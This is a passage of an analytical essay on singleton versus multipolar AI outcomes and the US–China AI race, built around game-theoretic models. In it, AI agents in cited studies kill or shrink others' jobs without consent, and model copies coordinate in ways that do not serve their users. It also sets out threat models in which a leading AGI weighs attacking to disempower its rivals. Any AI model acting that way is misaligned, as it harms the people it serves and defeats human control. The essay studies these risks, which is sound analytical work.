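- The leader can turn its greater capability into the power to stop its rivals.
- It chooses to do so, and nobody stops it first.

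Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about speed. Hanson accepted that a better design could make an AI improve faster, but found it hard to believe in growth so far out of proportion to anything earlier, such as a doubling every hour. He thought the crux was whether this growth would be much faster than the time rivals need to react. In the simplest case, the leader and a follower improve at the same steady rate, and the leader is R times as capable, where

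R = 2^(L/d)

A three-month lead could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how quickly capability doubles. If it doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if every week, about 8,000 times.

But R stays constant in this case, so compound growth alone does not widen a proportional lead. The lead widens if each doubling comes sooner than the last, or if the leader can slow its rivals down. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the follower gradually closes the gap. The formula also treats capability as a single number, and Hanson doubted whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe very different AIs.

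The other half of the dispute about speed was whether rivals could copy the leader. Yudkowsky distinguished three technological landscapes. In a smooth one, no developer can take everything, even if developers share nothing. In a steeper one, a developer that shares nothing can pull ahead, but sharing prevents this. In the third, progress comes in sudden jumps or is hard to share, and one developer may be able to take over regardless of any agreements among the others. He expected AI to fit the third. Because AI projects at the time wrote most of their own code, he compared them to species, which exchange genes only among their own members.

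Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a large head start on tools for improving tools, yet it displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He also thought that the advantage of going first had shrunk over time, mainly because information leaks more easily. Early humans displaced their competitors, farmers displaced some of theirs, and Edinburgh, where Hanson placed the start of the Industrial Revolution, gained only a modest advantage.

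Yudkowsky could reply that AI is more like the arrival of human intelligence than like a new tool, and the two never settled which comparison was right. The basement setting now looks less plausible than the rest of the scenario, since by Belfield's figures frontier training costs far more than any small team could afford. That affects who could lead more than whether the leader could pull away, because a giant company can also keep its discoveries to itself.

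Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, for reasons that don't depend on fast self-improvement. Societies have grown from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions, and he expects the trend to continue. Better surveillance could contribute to it, and so could a catastrophe, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Slow AI progress would therefore block only one route to a singleton, and wouldn't imply that the world will stay multipolar.

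### Why several powers might survive

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take up what they call the polarity problem: if there is at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI, how likely is it that a single superintelligence ends up shaping the future? Their simplest model has two AGIs. The one that arrives first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, and the one that arrives later prepares a defence. Let AT be the time needed for the attack, DT the time needed for the defence, and LT the later AGI's lag. Each also needs a time TT to become capable of either. Counting from the moment the leader begins to develop, the earliest attack comes at TT + AT and the earliest defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

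AT < LT + DT

TT appears on both sides and cancels, which is surprising given how much argument there has been about the speed of self-improvement. In the model, which assumes that both AGIs develop equally fast, speed matters only if it changes the lag or the time needed for attack or defence.

The chance of a single victor depends on the average lag and on how long attack and defence take. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, with little uncertainty about any of these figures, a single victor is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the chance of a single victor is about 0.3 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively suspect that lags and defence times are both likely to exceed attack times, which would favour a single victor. One reason is that in computer security an attacker needs to find only one flaw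 that the defender has missed. Attack is therefore easier when neither side invests much, although heavy investment may reverse this.

However, an AGI that could win might still prefer not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, the leader weighs the value of winning (W), of leaving its rivals alone (N) and of attacking and failing (F). If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

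p > (N − F) / (W − F)

If, for illustration, a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking (N) is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance against a single rival, it attacks. If it must defeat five rivals separately, with the same odds against each, its chance of beating them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so it does not attack. Profitable trade with the others would make it more cautious by raising N. Uncertainty about whether it really is in the lead would also make it more cautious, because an AGI that prepares an attack while a hidden leader does the same may have no defence when that leader attacks.

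This is the best argument for expecting several powers to survive, but it assumes that each rival is a separate obstacle. If five rivals all run the same vulnerable software, one attack might defeat them all. Cooperation may instead make them harder to defeat, since a leader that could beat any one of them might lose to an alliance. Weaker states have often contained a stronger one in this way. To do the same against an AGI, the weaker parties would have to recognize the threat and trust one another within the leader's attack time, and people who expect that time to be days have good reason to doubt that they could.

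### Which would be better

Whether a singleton is likely and whether it is desirable are separate questions, since a person can consistently expect one and dread it. The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson repeatedly mixed the two. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because its inhabitants would waste their resources on defence, race one another to seize the rest of space, and have no way to stop atrocities on other people's property. Hanson agreed that we might want a singleton if we could choose which sort, but he feared the war that might be needed to create one. He warned that people who treat a technology as a total war can bring that war about.

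Yudkowsky's conclusion was milder than his language. He held that a good future needs, "if not a singleton", then certain stable properties that hold everywhere and are enough to prevent the worst things. Many powers might guarantee those properties by agreement.

The main argument against a singleton is that nobody could correct its mistakes. A state with a ruinous economic system loses ground to its competitors. Its people emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, and better-run countries provide a model for reformers. Bostrom points out that none of this protects a civilization ruled by a bad singleton, and that such a singleton might last forever if its surveillance and security were good enough. If the singleton is an AI, its makers must get alignment right the first time. If there are many AIs and no single one can do irreparable harm, developers can learn from the faults of the early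 ones.

A world with many powers can also make irreversible mistakes. Another commenter on *singletons rule ok* argued that uncertainty about morality is a reason to favour a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonists. This relies on the large assumption that a singleton would be willing to give up power, but lock-in is still a danger with many powers as well as with one.

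Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. People would then have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler if there were a single AGI, while in a large population about a tenth of the AGIs would side with humanity and could bargain for it. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main caveat is that humanity could become a civilian casualty of persistent conflict, and they accept that a single AGI might be safer if such conflict is likely enough.

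Whether 20 AGIs are safer than one depends heavily on how much a single AI can do. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and the probability that at least one is misaligned is almost 100 per cent. Twenty are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned AGI can protect everybody, but more dangerous if a single misaligned AGI can kill everybody. As with rival projects, the number matters less if the AIs share flaws.

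Counting aligned AIs may also miss the problem. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a world of many actors could fail without any of them intending it. Companies replace their managers with AI, and those that do it most thoroughly outcompete the rest. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, and their production gradually uses up things people need to live, such as drinking water and breathable air. No AI seizes power, so there is no single AI to switch off, and each may even be doing what its owner asked. A regulator with authority over all the companies could stop the process, but competing states might each hesitate to restrain their own. Competition can also erode values more slowly, if those who spend some of their resources on other people keep losing ground to those who don't.

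### An experiment with agents that share resources

Some evidence about coordination comes from much smaller settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, handle several people's competing requests for one resource. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five frontier models in each. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. In each scenario, either one agent (a coordinator) served everybody, or each person had a separate agent. The separate agents could message one another in some runs but not in others.

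The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more than the budget allowed, and the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most.

| Average share of the best achievable result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

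Some of the failure came from inaction, as the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent when teams grew from 4 agents to 16. Agents built on other models often killed or shrank one another's jobs without consent, and the runs in which they did so usually scored higher. Messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81 per cent) than with them (about 70 per cent), probably because the agents could already read shared patient notes.

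Better organization removed much of the gap and sometimes reversed it. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time and the coordinator 84.3 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the team clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what other callers said, its success rate rose to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator did not have those instructions, so this is not a fair comparison between one agent and many, but they raised the team's success rate by 24.8 percentage points, more than the original gap of 13.8.

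These results support the modest claim that agents with reasonable aims can waste a shared resource even when none of them is hostile. *CooperBench*, a set of programming tasks, similarly reports that agents succeeded about 30 per cent less often when working together than when working alone, partly because they broke their commitments.

*Worse Together* tested four settings, which provide very little evidence about whether states, companies or superintelligences would do better under one authority. The coordinator served everyone because the researchers had told it to, whereas the main fear about a singleton is that it won't serve everyone. No agent could conquer the others, form a lasting alliance or leave. A failed run wasted a simulated night's computing or left patients without appointments, and then the researchers started another.

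### Four hard cases

The debate combines at least six questions: how many actors there are at the top, whether they decide together, whether anyone can contest their power, whose values count, how long the arrangement will last, and whether attack is easier than defence. These questions are hard to tell apart in ordinary examples, such as a world dictator, who is one actor nobody can contest, or today's great powers, which are several actors that can contest one another. The invented arrangements in the table are harder to classify as one dominant power or many.

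| | Treaty body with inspectors | Thousand copies of one model with rival owners | Two rivals who strike a bargain | Singleton that only enforces peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors at the top | Many states | Many owners, one model | Two, acting as one | One |
| Joint decisions | On AI only | Perhaps unplanned | On whatever the bargain covers | Only on the use of force |
| Who can contest it | Any strong state | Owners, if they can change models | Each rival, but perhaps no outsider | Nobody |
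| Whose values count | The member states' | The owners' and the developer's | The two rivals' | Mostly everyone's, but its makers' on what counts as peace |
| How long it lasts | While members comply | While owners keep the model | While neither can win outright | Perhaps forever |
| If attack gets easier | Cheating pays more | One flaw exposes all copies | The bargain may collapse | Little changes |

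An inspection body that can only report violations is not a singleton, because a great power can expel the inspectors. If the body could shut down any data centre in the world and no state could resist, it would be supreme over AI, but states would still control taxes and borders. A world with one authority on one subject and many on the rest doesn't fit well anywhere on a line from "one" to "many".

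Whether copies of a single model amount to one power or many depends on whether one counts models or owners. The copies might work together against their owners' wishes. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, instances of one model have coordinated with other agents across separate test runs. But identical agents can also interfere with one another. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave three identical copies of Claude contradictory tasks on a shared server. As the title indicates, the copies reached a truce that did not serve their users.

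Copies may also make the same choice without coordinating, which can be harmful. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents built on the same model. To finish all eight of its jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to one resource and at least two to another. When each agent in a group received a different random number, nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The overall split of requests hardly changed (158 of 216 went to the first resource, against 160 without distinct numbers), but the choices within each group were better mixed. So a thousand copies could act as one power, as a thousand quarrelling ones, or as a crowd that makes the same choice without coordinating. Whoever can retrain every copy may matter more than any of the owners.

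Whether two rivals who bargain and then act as one count as one power or two depends on the definition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, so for them the outcome is multipolar whether the two cooperate or fight. On Bostrom's definition, the pair would be a singleton if the bargain were binding and nobody else could threaten it. Bostrom's definition is probably more useful to everyone outside the bargain, because a dissident from one of two hostile powers can seek shelter with the other, but not if the two have agreed to return each other's dissidents.

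The peace enforcer is a singleton by definition, yet most of life under it would look multipolar. It would prevent war between AIs, but not the failure Critch describes, unless the peace it enforced included protection from economic ruin. Who controls it also matters. One commenter on *singletons rule ok* feared any absolute power, even a democratic one, because a tyrant would eventually seize it. Yudkowsky replied that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt a well-designed AI, though he conceded that trusting the humans who set it up is not simple.

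### How the axis fares on the four tests

The choice between one dominant power and many bundles three questions that hard cases show to be separate: how many actors there are, whether decisions are made jointly, and whether power can be contested. Someone who wants a single dominant power in order to stop arms races needs only joint decisions, while someone who fears tyranny needs only for power to remain contestable. The two could agree on an inspection treaty that strong states can leave, although it would satisfy neither completely.

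The axis fails the sign test because moving from one power to several helps if aligned AIs can defend people against misaligned ones, but hurts if a single attacker can destroy everything. It also fails the spread test because multipolar worlds vary as widely as singletons do, from peaceful trade to the slow ruin Critch describes. And it omits at least one arrangement people could try to build, in which many powers share an enforceable veto over a few very dangerous acts but otherwise remain independent.

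Defenders of the one-or-many axis can reasonably reply that people may have to influence how many powers there are before they know whether any AI is aligned, and that they may not get a second chance. If a decisive strategic advantage is permanent, preventing anyone from gaining one preserves the chance to fix everything else later. This is a strong argument for delaying the choice of a ruler, as long as the rivals do not destroy one another or the world in the meantime.

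## Whether AI development is a race

Most talk of an AI race between the United States and China starts from the idea that AI could give one country lasting dominance over the others, which would give each a strong reason to build it first. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the task to winning the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes politicians of both parties using similar language.

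Calling AI development a race involves four claims: there is a finish line, only two competitors matter, the winner gets a prize, and speed is the way to win. These claims have different supporters and rest on different evidence.

The finish line of the AI race is usually taken to be AGI. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls people "sprinters" if they expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably keep its advantage forever. Webster counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among them, along with some national security experts. Part of their evidence is that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts forecast. That is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but it does not show that the race would end when AGI arrived.

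The evidence that China is also racing to build AGI is mixed. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. But according to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and the state has made no concerted effort to pool compute. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China may be pursuing AGI in secret, as Webster notes, but a secret programme would have far less hardware than the American companies.

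Americans who want to win the AI race disagree about what winning means. For many officials under President Biden, it meant gaining a decisive strategic advantage. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". A country pursuing the first goal would keep its best chips from its rival, while a country pursuing the second would sell them as widely as it could.

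Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

### How the race story reached Washington

American fears of losing to China date mainly from the 2017 Chinese plan. That year, according to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

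Defence companies made a similar argument for military spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended in 2021 that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, senior officials began to worry about AGI in particular, and the controls became a way to stop China from reaching it first.

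President Trump kept the race framing but drew different conclusions from it. He revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. The Action Plan, released six months later, called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI.

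Many of those who described AI development as a race stood to gain from that description. Alexandr Wang, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war", ran Scale AI, which had a $249 million defence contract. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would let China take the lead. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips abroad, argues that America wins by sharing its technology. The publication Transformer discloses its own interest, as its main funder also paid for work at RAND and another think tank that influenced Biden's policy.

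These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not refute them. Webster warns against dismissing the sprinters on these grounds, because some have no company to promote. More tellingly, people have used the same story to argue for both restricting and expanding chip exports, so someone who accepts that there is a race still has to decide what would win it.

### RAND's model of the race

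Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND modeled the race as a simple mathematical game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B, which includes its gains from adopting the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risks of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

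The two countries are in the same position, so the table gives the payoffs for only one of them.

| What the countries do | Expected payoff to one country |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c |

If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, and loses c. If its rival accelerates, it gains the same amount and loses nothing extra, because it has to pay c anyway. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does but both would be better off holding back, when

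(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries face a coordination game. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to accelerate if the other accelerates.

To illustrate both cases with invented numbers, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Payoff to one country | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) | Coordination game (c = 30) |
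|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With c at 10, accelerating beats holding back by 66 to 60 against a cautious rival and by 50 to 34 against a fast one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. With c at 30, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 46. Holding back is still risky, because a country that does so alone gets only 14. A country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 16/30, or about 53 per cent, likely to do the same. If c were 20, the threshold would be 80 per cent. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

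They also consider a version in which the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both have agreed to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both will accelerate from then on. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, and ignoring whatever AI earns before AGI arrives, a country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 51.6 on average, less than the 60 from keeping it. If the chance is 90 per cent, breaking it is worth 64.4 and the agreement collapses. The break-even chance is 62.5 per cent.

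The race story therefore depends heavily on the belief that AGI is imminent. With the same payoffs, two countries can cooperate if they expect AGI to take many rounds, but not if they expect it in the next one. Cooperation also depends on each country noticing within a round if the other cheats.

### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues assume that there are two players, that AGI is a sudden break with earlier AI, and that only one country can be first. These assumptions make up most of what "race" means, so the model cannot show that there is one, though it can show how the best choice changes with the size of the prize and the risk. Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that later work could change, such as equal payoffs and shared beliefs about the dangers.

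The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that a single accelerating country creates the whole cost c, so a second adds no danger. Suppose instead that each accelerating country adds 20 to the cost, and keep the other invented numbers. Against a cautious rival, a country gets 56 by accelerating now and 60 by holding back. Against a fast rival, it gets 20 by accelerating and 24 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by holding back *whatever the other does*, and needs no agreement to do so. In the original model, where the cost is 20 however many accelerate, a country facing a fast rival gets 40 by accelerating and only 24 by holding back.

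Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide their companies and can always speed them up by moving resources away from safety. Real governments have less control. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, writes that before January 2025 neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved. Chinese AI companies mostly compete with one another, though the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. In the United States, the safety commitments that companies made in September 2026 are voluntary. Companies in both countries could therefore accelerate even if both governments preferred the baseline pace.

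### Whether speed serves the racer

Katja Grace objects that people can act as if they are in a race when they are not. If chess champions played chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, it still would not be a chess tournament. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city can't work out whether it wants one just from seeing other cities pull theirs in.

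Grace questions whether A is greater than B in RAND's model, that is, whether coming first is better than coming second. A country that builds an AI it cannot control might be worse off than a rival that did not build one. Grace does not show that this is so, but the burden of proof matters because people use the race to justify imposing serious risks on others and giving up on agreements, and both justifications depend on racing being in the racers' interest.

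The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that winning would bring little lasting advantage, because new AI methods spread quickly. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. Companies also train their models on rivals' outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with its models. The leader's progress therefore helps its followers, and customers can switch easily between models of similar quality. If this is right, A − B is small and x is close to one half, so accelerating gains very little.

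Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment for decades, because both depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. The United States may therefore keep a lead in hardware longer than a lead in algorithms. The policy they recommend for chips and electricity could be worthwhile even if AI development has no finish line.

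Arbel and Tokson's answer to self-improving AI is weaker. They expect diminishing returns, partly because performance has improved only slowly as developers add more computation. But that pattern comes from adding computation to known methods, and an AI that does research might find better ones. Their argument that rivals would start improving their own systems in the same way is more convincing. To turn its lead into lasting dominance, the leader would then have to keep speeding up or stop its rivals, and stopping a nuclear-armed rival might mean war.

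### A marathon of adoption

Others accept that there is a contest but think the United States is preparing for the wrong one. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy does best. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote it, explained in an interview, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, because people had to develop other technologies, such as steam turbines, before it could. Ding therefore cares less about which country has the best laboratories than about whether small businesses in Iowa or the Chinese province of Qinghai can use what the laboratories invent.

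The sprint and the marathon call for different policies. Webster writes that a government expecting a sprint would build huge data centres for training, hoard chips and perhaps scrap a new fighter aircraft to pay for them. One expecting a marathon would build smaller data centres close to users, train more engineers and expand the electricity grid. In August 2025, Webster recommended the marathon while staying ready to sprint, because AGI seemed unlikely soon. That reason weakens as AI improves. The spread of electricity may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, since AI can help businesses adopt it.

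People who agree that adoption matters can still disagree about who is ahead. In the 2023 Senate testimony *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding measured China by its capacity to spread inventions, and by that measure it looked far from being a science and technology superpower. Graylin thinks China is gaining an advantage in deployment, based on 2026 figures showing that ByteDance's chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over 700 million times. These figures do not settle the matter, because downloads and chatbot use are weak evidence of whether a factory or hospital works better.

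Calling AI development a marathon still treats it as a single race with one winner. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* goes further and distinguishes at least five races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could lead in the first and trail in the others, so asking who is winning overall makes sense only after deciding how to weigh the races against each other.

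### The countries outside the race

All these versions of the race have two main competitors. Aleksei Turobov of the University of Cambridge argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) that focusing on these two hides work on AI rules elsewhere. Turobov and colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They found that the bodies mostly wanted the same things, such as accountability for decisions made with AI, data protection and help for workers, although they had expected a split along geopolitical lines.

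The bodies pursue these aims in different ways. To make AI decisions open to challenge, members of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasize approval by human officials, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turobov thinks countries can cooperate by recognizing each other's rules as equivalent in effect, without making them identical.

Formal agreement does not give these bodies control over frontier models, most of which come from American and Chinese companies. Someone worried about a military breakthrough could reasonably say that the United States and China matter far more than other countries. But if winning means that the world runs on American technology, other countries help decide who wins, because they choose whose technology to buy and where to allow data centres. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in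 July 2026.

### Why a short lead could still matter

The critics mostly argue that no lead will last, but sprinters can reply that a short lead may be enough. As Webster describes their view, early advantages bring large productivity gains that reinforce themselves, so a few months' lead at the right moment could be worth more than years at any other time. A short lead could also allow a successful attack, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of two AGIs. And a leader could use its lead to slow down and make its systems safer.

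The length of the lead matters to all three arguments. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months. A lead that short leaves little time for caution, but might still be long enough for a cyberattack.

Even a small chance that the lead is decisive can account for most of the expected value of coming first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 1,000 more than coming second if the lead is decisive and only 10 more if it is not, and that the chance of a decisive lead is 5 per cent. The expected value of A − B is then 59.5, of which 50 comes from the unlikely case. With x still at 0.3, accelerating gains 0.2 × 59.5, or about 12. The race can therefore matter even if leads usually fade. The same reasoning applies to unlikely disasters. If accelerating raised the chance of a catastrophe that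 would lose 1,000 by just 1.2 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the gain.

Nuclear weapons make it less likely that a lead in AI would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces in a first strike. No attacker could rehearse such a strike in realistic conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might attack first.

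Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race to AGI could be safer than a slow one if states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is. This works only if states are open about their progress, but a country that believes it is nearing a permanent advantage has a strong reason to hide how close it is.

### Races to the top and to the bottom

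Companies race too, and the phrases "race to the bottom" and "race to the top" are claims about what they compete on. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts its safety work to keep up with rivals that have cut theirs. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already causes AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as models become more capable. In a race to the top, a company that improves its safety wins customers, staff or political goodwill, so its rivals have to improve too.

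Whether companies race to be safer or only to be faster depends partly on how safety work affects their sales. Suppose that a month of testing loses a company 5 per cent of its customers to faster rivals, but that a reputation for safety attracts 8 per cent more. The company will test, and its rivals will probably follow. If customers cannot tell which companies have tested their models, testing will not attract the extra 8 per cent, and the company will no longer have a reason to do it. Competition also does little to protect people who are not customers. A business that buys a chatbot to answer its post has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop strangers from using the same model to design a weapon.

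Governments can change what companies earn from safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. They expect companies to join because members could charge governments more and would avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Arbel and Tokson argue that legal liability gives companies a reason to spend time on testing, but that the national race weakens this reason by giving them an excuse to hurry.

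Competition between companies can improve or damage safety while competition between countries stays the same. The argument that competition with China forces American companies to neglect safety combines two claims that need separate evidence.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China both cooperated and competed on AI in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected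 the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip rules. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

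After that meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he saw no conflict between this agreement and competition. He also said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

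A strict race, in which each side gains only what the other loses, fits these events badly. RAND's model fits them better, because two countries can share a danger and still both want to come first. However, the incident channel does not provide what the model's cooperative outcome requires. It lets a country report that something has gone wrong, but not see whether the other is accelerating. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as late as 17 November had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

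Chip controls could in principle make caution easier. Suppose they gave the United States a 90 per cent chance of coming first at the baseline pace and 95 per cent if it accelerated. With the earlier values of 100 for first place and 20 for second, the United States would gain only 0.05 × 80 = 4 by accelerating, less than the 10 it would lose. It would then do better at the baseline pace, but it might not choose that, and the controls might not hold China back for long. Graylin argues that they push China to develop its own chips sooner. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the American chips it may still buy, because it is trying to develop its own, but he thinks it is probably many years behind.

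### Testing the race frame

"Race" fails the bundling test because it combines separate claims about the finish line, the rival, the prize and the value of speed, and a person can accept some of them without the others. Ding rejects the idea of a finish line but still sees a rival. Sacks and the Biden officials agreed on the rival but wanted different prizes, so they disagreed about selling chips. Evidence that China is a serious competitor supports the claim about a rival but not the other three.

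Under RAND's condition, accelerating against a rival that holds back is good for a country when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and bad when it is less. Either result is plausible because experts disagree greatly about how dangerous hurried development would be. A politician who says that America must go faster is therefore making a judgement about that risk, whether or not they mention it.

"Racing" is a poor label for a budget or a bill because it covers policies that differ from one another as much as some of them differ from restraint. A government could race by training the largest possible model, by modernizing the grid or by selling chips to most of the world. Only the first requires much haste with frontier models, and a country could modernize its grid while its AI companies paused development.

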